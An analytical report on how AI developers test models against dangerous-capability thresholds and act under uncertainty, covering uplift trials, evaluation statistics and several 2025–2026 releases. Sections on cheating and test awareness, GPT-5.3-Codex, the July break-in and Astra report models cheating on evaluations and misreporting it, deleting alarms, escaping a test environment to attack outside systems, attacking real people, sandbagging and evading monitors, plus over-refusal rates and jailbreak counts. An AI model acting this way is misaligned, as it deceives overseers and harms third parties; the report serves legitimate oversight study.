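Ho and Berg rate the Virology Capabilities Test more highly. It tests whether models can troubleshoot laboratory work, often from images, using practical knowledge that is hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A higher score from a model is clear evidence of useful knowledge, even if the model is only picking answers from a list.

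Agent tasks come closer to real work because a single mistake can ruin every later step. On Anthropic's virology tasks, the model had to get every subtask right to succeed. Expert red-teaming is the most open-ended of the four methods and can reveal problems that no question-writer anticipated. Staff from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days probing Opus 4 and reported substantially increased risk in certain parts of the route to a biological weapon, along with errors by the model that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic set no numerical cut-off for this exercise and relied instead on the experts' opinion of whether releasing the model without stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk.

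Most misuse thresholds concern uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Only uplift trials measure this, and they are rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with one, though Ho and Berg mention an earlier trial for Meta's Llama 3.

### Anthropic's weapons-planning trial

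In the trial for Opus 4, each participant had up to two days to write a detailed plan covering the whole process of acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic recruited outside participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and put them in groups of eight to ten. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. They could use its extended thinking and research tools, but got no advice on how to do so. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

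Anthropic derived two cut-offs from its analysis of the threat. If people using the model scored at least five times as high as the control group, the model would create significant additional risk. If they scored no more than 2.8 times as high, the risk would stay acceptable.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
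| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Every participant had at least one critical failure. Anthropic decided that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. Opus 4 was also under the 2.8 cut-off, but close enough that Anthropic would not rule out that it had crossed the threshold.

That caution seems justified, because the uplift figure is a ratio and depends heavily on the control group, which was small and had a low score. If the true average without the model were 20% instead of 25%, the same 63% average with the model would be an uplift of 3.15, above the cutoff. Anthropic also warned that a written plan is a much weaker test than a real attempt, which takes laboratory skill, materials and persistence.

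The upper cut-off is harder to defend. Ho and Berg point out that the control group scored 25%, which puts a cut-off of five times that score at 125%. If the scale stops at 100%, no model could have reached the cut-off in this trial, however dangerous it was. The scale may go higher, but Anthropic published neither the range nor the rubric. There are good reasons to keep a rubric for bioweapons plans private, but they don't apply to the maximum score.

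Trials on paper can't measure hands-on skill, which some skeptics think is the main obstacle for amateurs. Ho and Berg suspect the skeptics overstate this objection, but agree that only physical trials could settle the matter. Even a laboratory trial could mislead. It would exaggerate the danger if the harmless stand-in were too easy or the organisers supplied equipment that a terrorist would have to find, and understate it if participants gave up sooner than a terrorist would.

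### Later trials

A year later, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview included an uplift trial, based on a virology protocol, that counted critical failures instead of giving percentage scores. People with only the internet averaged 11.6 critical failures, compared with 6.5 for people with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 for people with Mythos Preview, according to the jc-aiwiki entry *Claude Mythos Preview*.

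The newer model removed 63% of the critical failures, and the older one removed 44%. If a single critical failure is enough to make a project fail, reducing the number from twelve to four does not help. But the reduction does help a persistent team that can find and fix its mistakes, because the team has far fewer to fix. Neither result can be compared with the 2025 figure of 2.53, because both the task and the measure changed.

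To test its higher threshold, which covers new weapons, Anthropic has asked teams of experts to work with the model on demanding scientific problems. In the November 2026 round, which tested Claude Mythos 5.2, one scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare earths. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In the first scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the second 14 of 16, said that they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the previous model tested. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

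Participants and graders estimated the time saved in this exercise, whereas the 2025 trial measured a difference between groups. People often misjudge how long a task would have taken them another way. The feasibility scores are more informative, and they are the best evidence here that the model can't yet replace a leading specialist.

### Why ruling out is harder than detecting

A single genuine success shows that a model can do a task at least sometimes. A run of failures shows much less, and the arithmetic is simple. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate that is still compatible with n failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

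p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failures | Success rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A model could fail ten times in a row and still have a success rate of about one in four. Even a 3% success rate may be too high if an attacker can try repeatedly and recognise a success, since 50 attempts would give a 78% chance of at least one. Hackers can often do this because they can see whether they got in, but someone following instructions for growing a virus usually can't.

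The problem is worse in trials with people, because each participant counts as one attempt. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, nobody wrote a plan without a critical failure, but there were only ten people in a group, so up to 26% of similar people might still be able to. A trial would need 29 participants using the model, all of whom failed, to rule out the 10% chance of success that the Carnegie Endowment's primer gave as an example.

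These figures account only for chance. They hold only if the testers chose the right tasks, got the best performance out of the model, and made independent attempts. A hundred attempts at one task are weak evidence about a different task, and a better prompt might change the success rate. A developer needs only a valid demonstration to show that a model has crossed a threshold, but to rule that out it has to be right about all of the threat model, the proxies, the elicitation and the sample size.

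### Buffers and the interval between tests

An alert level gives no warning if a model can go from below the alert to above the real threshold between two rounds of testing. Anthropic's 2023 policy addressed this with a buffer meant to leave enough room below the threshold for a sixfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute takes better algorithms into account, so a model trained with twice the computation and methods twice as efficient has four times as much.

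To set such a buffer, testers must predict how a model's dangerous abilities will grow. They need to know, for example, that a model scoring 30% on a virology task today would still be no use to a novice after a sixfold increase. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it could not make such predictions confidently with its methods. It had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving smoothly with scale, but said it might need proper predictions later.

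The same review admitted three other shortfalls:

- Anthropic had completed its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of an ambiguous passage required.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering, and best-of-N, in which it makes several attempts and testers keep the best.

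The delay was trivial, and Anthropic used the time to improve its elicitation. The missing techniques were more serious, because anyone with access to the model could have used them. A model that gets a task right 10% of the time has a 65% chance of getting it right at least once in ten attempts, so a single attempt can make a fairly capable model look harmless. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. To its credit, it recorded the gaps in its internal report and then published them.

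Anthropic's revised policy, version 2.2, required a full round of tests when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and tools had accumulated. Because the comparison was with the last fully tested model, three successive upgrades of 1.7 times each would multiply to 4.9 times and trigger a new round. Anthropic based the second condition on time because it had no way to measure those improvements directly.

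Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* explains that Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, met neither of the schedule's conditions relative to Opus 4. The policy therefore required no new tests, although Anthropic still ran automated ones.

A testing interval is easier to follow than a buffer, but it doesn't establish how far the model is below the threshold. Version 2.2 still called for testers to forecast informally how much scores would rise before the next round, and to allow for customers fine-tuning the model or thieves improving a stolen copy. It acknowledged that such effects were very difficult to estimate. If a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit the increase to less than fourfold until stronger safeguards were ready.

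### Saturated tests and expert opinion

A rule-out test stops working once models pass it. By May 2025, this had already happened with the Virology Capabilities Test at Anthropic. Even Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, scored above the alert level, which Anthropic had set at the experts' score of 22.1%. Ho and Berg found the same pattern across most public biology benchmarks, where models went from mostly below human experts in early 2023 to clearly above them about two years later. In cybersecurity, Mowshowitz considered one of Anthropic's tests, ExploitBench, essentially saturated by November 2026, but Mythos 5.2 had solved only 341 of the 869 problems in another, ExploitGym. Some of those problems have no solution.

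Harder tests would help, but they have been slow to arrive. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September, reports that Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for its novel-weapons threshold since 28 May 2026. The reviewers also doubted whether one existing test, on designing RNA sequences, brought out the model's full ability. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours for using tools and a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do much better on hard problems when they can work for longer, so a larger allowance would have been a cheap way to check whether the test understated the model's ability.

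As the benchmarks become less useful, the decision depends more on the judgment of a few experts. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says that possibly fewer than ten experts assessed that model, with only three assessing chemical weapons. The reviewers nevertheless agreed that it was probably below the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model below the threshold too, partly because it had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below it.

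This is a sensible way to reason about one model, but it doesn't establish in advance what would count as crossing the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 but complained that the company hadn't named a result that would have changed its mind. He worries that a series of modest improvements will eventually add up to a dangerous model without any single test detecting it. Anthropic could address much of this by publishing a feasibility score, or a list of weaknesses overcome, that would trigger the threshold next time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) candidly says that the company can't yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will be decisive, but this doesn't resolve Mowshowitz's complaint.

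To judge whether a model can automate AI research, companies often rely on their own employees. Staff surveys ask people who use the model every day whether it could do a junior colleague's job. These employees know that job better than any outside tester, but they are few, they have a stake in the company, and they may be slow to notice how much of their work the model now does. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

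### Cheating and test awareness

Models can also distort a test by cheating. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each and reported in July 2026 that all five had cheated (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). The models looked up answers online, got around network restrictions, probed the testing software or guessed. When the institute asked them about it afterwards, their answers acknowledged cheating less than half the time.

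Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. That error is on the safe side when testers are trying to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but it makes the scores hard to interpret. The cheating itself can also be better evidence of hacking ability than the test result. In one case, the institute had set up a test wrongly and nobody could solve it. The model being tested ran code on an outside service and used it to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems.

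More troublingly, a model may recognise a test and hold back, so that it looks less capable or better behaved than it is. Recent models do think about being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

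A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that possibility. Anthropic has tried to measure how often it does act on it, in behavioral audits that use interpretability tools to examine what the model is computing internally. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic barely estimated how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

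The objection is a good one because the direction of the effect matters. A model that tries harder when it suspects a test doesn't undermine a rule-out evaluation, but one that deliberately underperforms could make the evaluation worthless, and running it more times wouldn't help. None of the figures above shows that Mythos 5.2 underperformed in a weapons test. Developers could look for this by comparing scores on tasks where the model suspects a test with scores on similar tasks where it doesn't, though that gets harder as there are fewer tasks where it doesn't suspect one.

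Anthropic says that when its models suspect they are being tested, it is harder to predict how they will behave in real use, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). To assess its models, the company also draws on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use and testing by outsiders. Its August 2026 Risk Report had already listed a related limitation of its argument about misalignment, which was that test awareness might be more common than the company believed.

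In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise testers to count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real. Good behavior from a model that suspects a test deserves much less weight. The investigators studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a cyber evaluation, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replays, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

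## Acting when a threshold is reached or cannot be ruled out

Tests often leave doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the developer still has to decide on what terms to release it. Anthropic and OpenAI now both follow a precautionary rule of applying a threshold's safeguards if they can't rule out that the model has crossed it.

### What the precautionary rule gains and costs

The main benefit of acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out is that nobody has to wait for proof that a slow laboratory trial might provide while a terrorist could be using the model. The rule also makes developers bear some of the cost of uncertainty, which gives a company that considers its model harmless and its safeguards expensive a reason to pay for better tests.

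Much of the remaining burden falls on people doing legitimate work, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 conversations in a million are dangerous, and that a filter stops 90% of them and wrongly stops one in a thousand of the rest. It would stop 90 dangerous conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of those it stopped would be harmless. The people wrongly blocked are likely to be biologists and security researchers, whose ordinary questions look most like an attacker's. If the model was actually below the threshold, stopping the 90 dangerous conversations would also have prevented little harm.

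Outsiders also can't tell from a "cannot rule out" finding how likely the company thinks it is that the model has passed the threshold. A company could reach this finding for a model it thinks has a 5% chance of being past the threshold and for one it thinks has a 95% chance, and both would get the same safeguards.

### Weapons: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. After inconclusive tests, Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, though it had ruled out the need for anything stronger.

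Anthropic could act on an uncertain finding because it had started preparing early. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3 protections, but the company began building them anyway because it expected models in the near future to need them. Switching them on before they were clearly necessary also gave Anthropic time to find their faults.

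Anthropic aimed its classifiers at long sequences of help with a weapon and at universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on many questions. It didn't try to stop the model from giving single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. This narrow focus presumably reduced false alarms, though Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers might still affect some legitimate questions.

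Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One requires two people to authorise access. Another limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, which makes the weights slow to steal because they are so large. If the weights filled 1,000 gigabytes and the limit were 10 gigabytes an hour (both invented figures), a thief would need more than four days to copy them, and the security team might notice. The limits on data transfer were still preliminary in May 2025, and Anthropic had edited the security standard earlier that month.

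Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it has kept ASL-3 as its minimum.

OpenAI took a similar path. In June 2025, as its models approached High capability in biology, it described the safeguards and outside testing it was preparing, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. This was the first model it treated as High in biology. OpenAI called the decision precautionary, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It added a monitor in which a fast classifier picks out messages about biology and a slower model then checks whether the answer is safe to show the user.

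OpenAI was still calling the rating precautionary fourteen months later. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of whether a model could help a novice, and Astra exceeded the warning score on three. On one of those three, Astra exceeded the warning score of 80% only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, so that a cautious model doesn't look ignorant. This raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%. OpenAI thinks that two of those three tests may no longer be hard enough to be useful, and that laboratory studies could yet change its conclusion.

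The safeguards have become stricter for everyone. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The added protection is probably worth the extra refusals if these models can guide a novice through making a weapon, but not otherwise. The laboratory work would help settle whether they can, so OpenAI has a strong reason to finish it.

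### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind distinguishes an early warning from a finding that a model has reached a CCL, so it can respond in stages. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL. It thought a later version might reach the CCL within months, so it began its response plan and sped up work on safeguards. Later that year Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which spends longer reasoning, reached the alert threshold for weapons. By the time of Gemini 4 Argon, Google could no longer rule out that its model had reached various thresholds.

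A separate alert is useful because it comes while there is still time to build safeguards. OpenAI also has warning scores, but it gives a model that might be High the same label as one that certainly is. The weakness of Google DeepMind's approach is that outsiders may learn that an alert went off but still know very little about how the company responded.

### Cyberattack: GPT-5.3-Codex

In November 2025 OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, below its High capability threshold for cyberattack, but expected its models to cross the threshold soon. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyberattack.

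OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each took three skills: finding serious flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do it at scale. It chose a test for each skill. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this model was the first to reach the warning score on all three. It did about as well as its predecessor on two of the tests but much better on the third, which used simulated computer networks, succeeding in 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8. In one scenario it set off alarms that should have ended its attempt, found a key that someone had left in a log, and used it to delete the alarms. OpenAI then fixed the oversight, and the model failed the corrected version.

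Other evidence suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex might be below the threshold. OpenAI considered high scores on all three tests necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might interrupt an attack. Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, gave the model a set of multi-stage attacks to carry out, and it completed none. OpenAI therefore said it could not be certain that the model had High capability but could not rule it out.

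As safeguards, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and sent suspicious traffic to an older, less capable model. OpenAI expected these measures to affect only a very small portion of traffic, according to its *Cyber Safety*. Security professionals could apply for fuller access through a vetting programme. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that OpenAI had also held back full access through its API, the interface that lets other software use the model automatically.

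OpenAI reported that, on test cases chosen to be difficult, its monitor caught 88.8% of the responses it should have caught. Only 24.1% of the responses it flagged should have been flagged, so about three in four alarms were false, although the proportion could be quite different in ordinary use. People hired to attack the monitor found six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, and Britain's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over these results, because someone who got past the monitor would still face other safeguards and might lose their account.

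### The complaint that OpenAI skipped a safeguard

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without a safeguard that its Preparedness Framework required. When a model reaches High capability in cyberattack, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before the company uses it internally on a large scale. OpenAI monitored its employees' use of the model, but the monitoring couldn't stop harm as it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use.

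OpenAI replied that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. It called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

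The text of the Preparedness Framework supports both readings in part. Its column of required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the next column, where OpenAI explains how such a model could cause harm. Elsewhere, though, the framework links a misalignment report to long-range autonomy. The Midas Project's reading is more natural because the safeguards column is the one that lists OpenAI's obligations.

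The deeper problem with OpenAI's defence is that it applied the precautionary rule to only one of the two abilities. OpenAI treated the model as High in cyberattack because it couldn't rule that out. For autonomy, it relied on the model not having demonstrated the ability, though it admitted that it had no robust test and used substitutes. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already had the world's best results on tests of how long a model can work alone. If OpenAI had applied the rule to both abilities, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

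The complaint mattered legally because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with penalties that can reach millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Several critics thought at least one of the models had already reached Critical capability (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). The Midas Project renewed its February complaint because the models had reportedly worked on their own for days.

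OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. It had a possible defence in the threshold's wording, which requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems. The founder of the Midas Project, who thought the models had crossed the threshold, conceded that this wording might require more severe flaws than the ones the models exploited. But a model can also qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal, and it is hard to see how OpenAI could have ruled that out in July. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, as High, and it has since deactivated the other, which was unreleased, according to Fortune (2026).

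OpenAI was much quicker with Astra, which had no part in that break-in. Its tests over a few days showed large gains in programming and hacking. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and said so publicly the next day. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

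| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding on Astra | What it paused or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | None yet | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | "Cannot rule out" Critical | Paused any Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Possibly Critical | Many Astra workloads still paused, and its largest planned training run on hold |
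| 28 August | Possibly Critical | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Critical | Some smaller experimental runs still on hold |
| 3 September | Critical | Released Astra |

On 7 August OpenAI promised to slow development until safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Work that met the new security requirements continued. This was milder than the halt OpenAI's framework prescribes for a Critical model. Applied in full, the precautionary rule would have required OpenAI to treat a possibly Critical model as Critical and stop all development. When OpenAI later confirmed the rating, it declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, so it never carried out the halt as written.

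There is a reasonable case for the milder version, because a company has to run a model to test whether it can control it. OpenAI also said it was moving safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first. But the framework doesn't include this exception, and the company that wanted to release the model decided how far the exception went.

To meet its security requirements, OpenAI isolated the computers that run code written by its models, cut riskier work off from the internet, and encrypted Astra's weights. It already required monitoring whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or testing. From 7 August it required the same whenever Astra used tools for any purpose. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and how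 it reasoned. The precautionary rule also applies to individual alarms. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitored.

The final rating relied heavily on two experiments in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, then only supervised it for safety and checked its results. In the first, Astra had to break into a widely used browser by finding previously unknown flaws. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it did so in another 12 hours. In the second experiment, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system, starting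 from an ordinary user account.

Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 problems that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest problems. A browser and an operating system are also rather few examples for a threshold worded in terms of "many" critical systems. OpenAI could have used that wording to argue for a lower rating, as it had in February over misalignment safeguards, but to its credit it rated Astra as Critical.

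### The terms of Astra's release

OpenAI released Astra to the public but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and then to vetted users of a programme called Daybreak Blue. Defenders use working demonstrations of an attack to check whether a flaw is serious. Astra completed 2.4% of test requests to build one with the ordinary safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Even with that access, it fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of cyber requests that went beyond the programme's purpose.

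Several measures reduce the danger from everyone else. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. Four outside companies looked for jailbreaks that would unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable, and found none. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks, and the company added defences against them.

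To guard against Astra acting on its own, OpenAI extended a version of its internal monitoring to customers. It also built a test, based on the July break-in, that checks whether a model will attack the surrounding systems when its assigned task is too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

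The monitoring depends partly on reading the model's reasoning, a weakness that may get worse. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI had to instruct the model to do this, and in general Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, OpenAI most needs the monitoring to work for Astra, and monitoring is less reliable when a model is good at evading it.

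OpenAI warned that these protections would sometimes slow or stop legitimate users' harmless work, including long tasks and tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

OpenAI has continued to hold models back, and in November gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of one that needed more time to meet its safety standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company says its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and says it decided to do so independently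 of any security incident.

### Claude Mythos Preview and caution without a threshold

Anthropic had faced a similar problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so it didn't require Anthropic to do anything about this ability. Anthropic still decided against a general release and gave the model to a limited group of partners for defensive work, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable.

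In one respect this was stricter than OpenAI's handling of Astra, which ordinary customers could use, within limits, two days after OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical. So a company can be cautious without a threshold. This company had its own reasons to be, since a wave of attacks made with its model would have seriously harmed its customers and its reputation.

But without a threshold, nobody outside Anthropic could know beforehand which abilities would lead it to restrict a model, or which safeguards would be enough for it to lift the restriction. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, critics could have called the release reckless, but they couldn't have cited a rule on cyberattacks in the Responsible Scaling Policy that it had broken. The Midas Project could make a specific accusation against OpenAI in February because OpenAI had put a specific requirement in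 writing.

### Whether thresholds changed what companies did

None of these findings prevented a release. Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the day their developers announced the stronger safeguards, and Astra came out less than four weeks after OpenAI first said it might be Critical.

The thresholds may still have had an effect, because a company that expects to reach one can prepare most of its safeguards beforehand. Anthropic started preparing for ASL-3 before it had a model that might need it. OpenAI spent months building the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Getting busy engineers to do this would probably have been harder without a written rule that could block the next release. But outsiders would also see a model arrive with its safeguards ready if the company had simply decided that whatever it had built was enough.

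The cases where something wasn't ready are more revealing. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards against misalignment in internal use, and it interpreted its framework as not requiring them. For Astra, it stopped a good deal of work and accepted high monitoring costs. Some of these measures followed directly from the 7 August finding, including the requirement to monitor Astra whenever it used tools. But the most dramatic step, a two-week training pause, was a response to the July break-in, and OpenAI might have taken it even without a framework.

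The thresholds have probably affected how companies release models, and how early they prepare, more than whether they release them. Their effect on whether companies release models has hardly been tested, because in each case the developer judged its own safeguards sufficient, and the Astra decision came just after an embarrassing failure had given OpenAI strong reason to be careful. A harder test would be a model that crosses a threshold when its safeguards are unfinished, a competitor is about to launch, and no recent failure has made the developer cautious.

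## Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold for automated AI research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this conclusion on what it expected of future models. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that model was below the threshold. Both statements can be true because Anthropic's policy has two ways to meet the threshold, one based on what its models can do and the other on how fast AI is improving.

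Companies set thresholds for AI research because a model that is good at it could help build a better successor, which could then help build the one after that. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes the end point, called recursive self-improvement, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. The danger starts before AI reaches that point. If dangerous abilities arrive twice as fast, a team that would have had a year between an early warning and a threshold has six months to build the same safeguards.

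### How the three companies define the threshold

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have two definitions, but Anthropic's two belong to a single threshold, which is crossed when either is met. Google DeepMind's rows below follow the wording of its 2025 framework.

| Threshold | What has to happen | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | The same researchers in 2024 |
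| OpenAI, Critical | An AI agent is better than human research scientists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the usual time, for several months running | Progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | People have used the model to develop AI, and AI progress has become substantially faster | Historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at about the same cost | The human team |
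| Anthropic, replacement route | Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at up to five times the cost | Its own staff |
| Anthropic, pace route | Anthropic observes or expects a doubled pace of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation | The pace it would expect without AI's help, and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without it |

Some of these definitions concern ability, so testers can apply them to a single model. The ones about pace require months of data on many models, and usually an argument about what caused the change, but they measure what people are worried about. A model could do 95% of a research team's work and still not cross the threshold under Anthropic's replacement route, because it couldn't decide which experiments were worth running. If that model doubled the speed of progress anyway, it would cross the threshold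 under the pace route.

The definitions also differ in how early a company could cross them. Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires that progress has already sped up. OpenAI describes its fivefold speed-up as a lagging indicator and the superhuman research agent as a leading one. Anthropic can cross its threshold just by expecting a speed-up, so its threshold is the easiest of the pace definitions to reach early and the hardest for an outsider to check.

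### Why twice a ninefold pace is 81-fold

Anthropic defines a doubled pace as making as much progress in one year as it would make in two years at the baseline. In its example, computing power for training triples over a baseline year, and better algorithms make each unit of computation three times as useful:

one baseline year: 3 × 3 = 9

two baseline years: 9 × 9 = 81

These gains multiply, so a developer that doubled its pace would get an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one. An 18-fold gain takes about 1.3 years at the baseline pace, so a developer that achieved it in one year would have sped up by about a third.

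A pace r times the baseline gives a yearly gain of 9^r. A pace of 1.5 times the baseline gives a 27-fold gain, and 1.9 times gives about 65-fold. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would give about 59,000-fold if it started from the same baseline.

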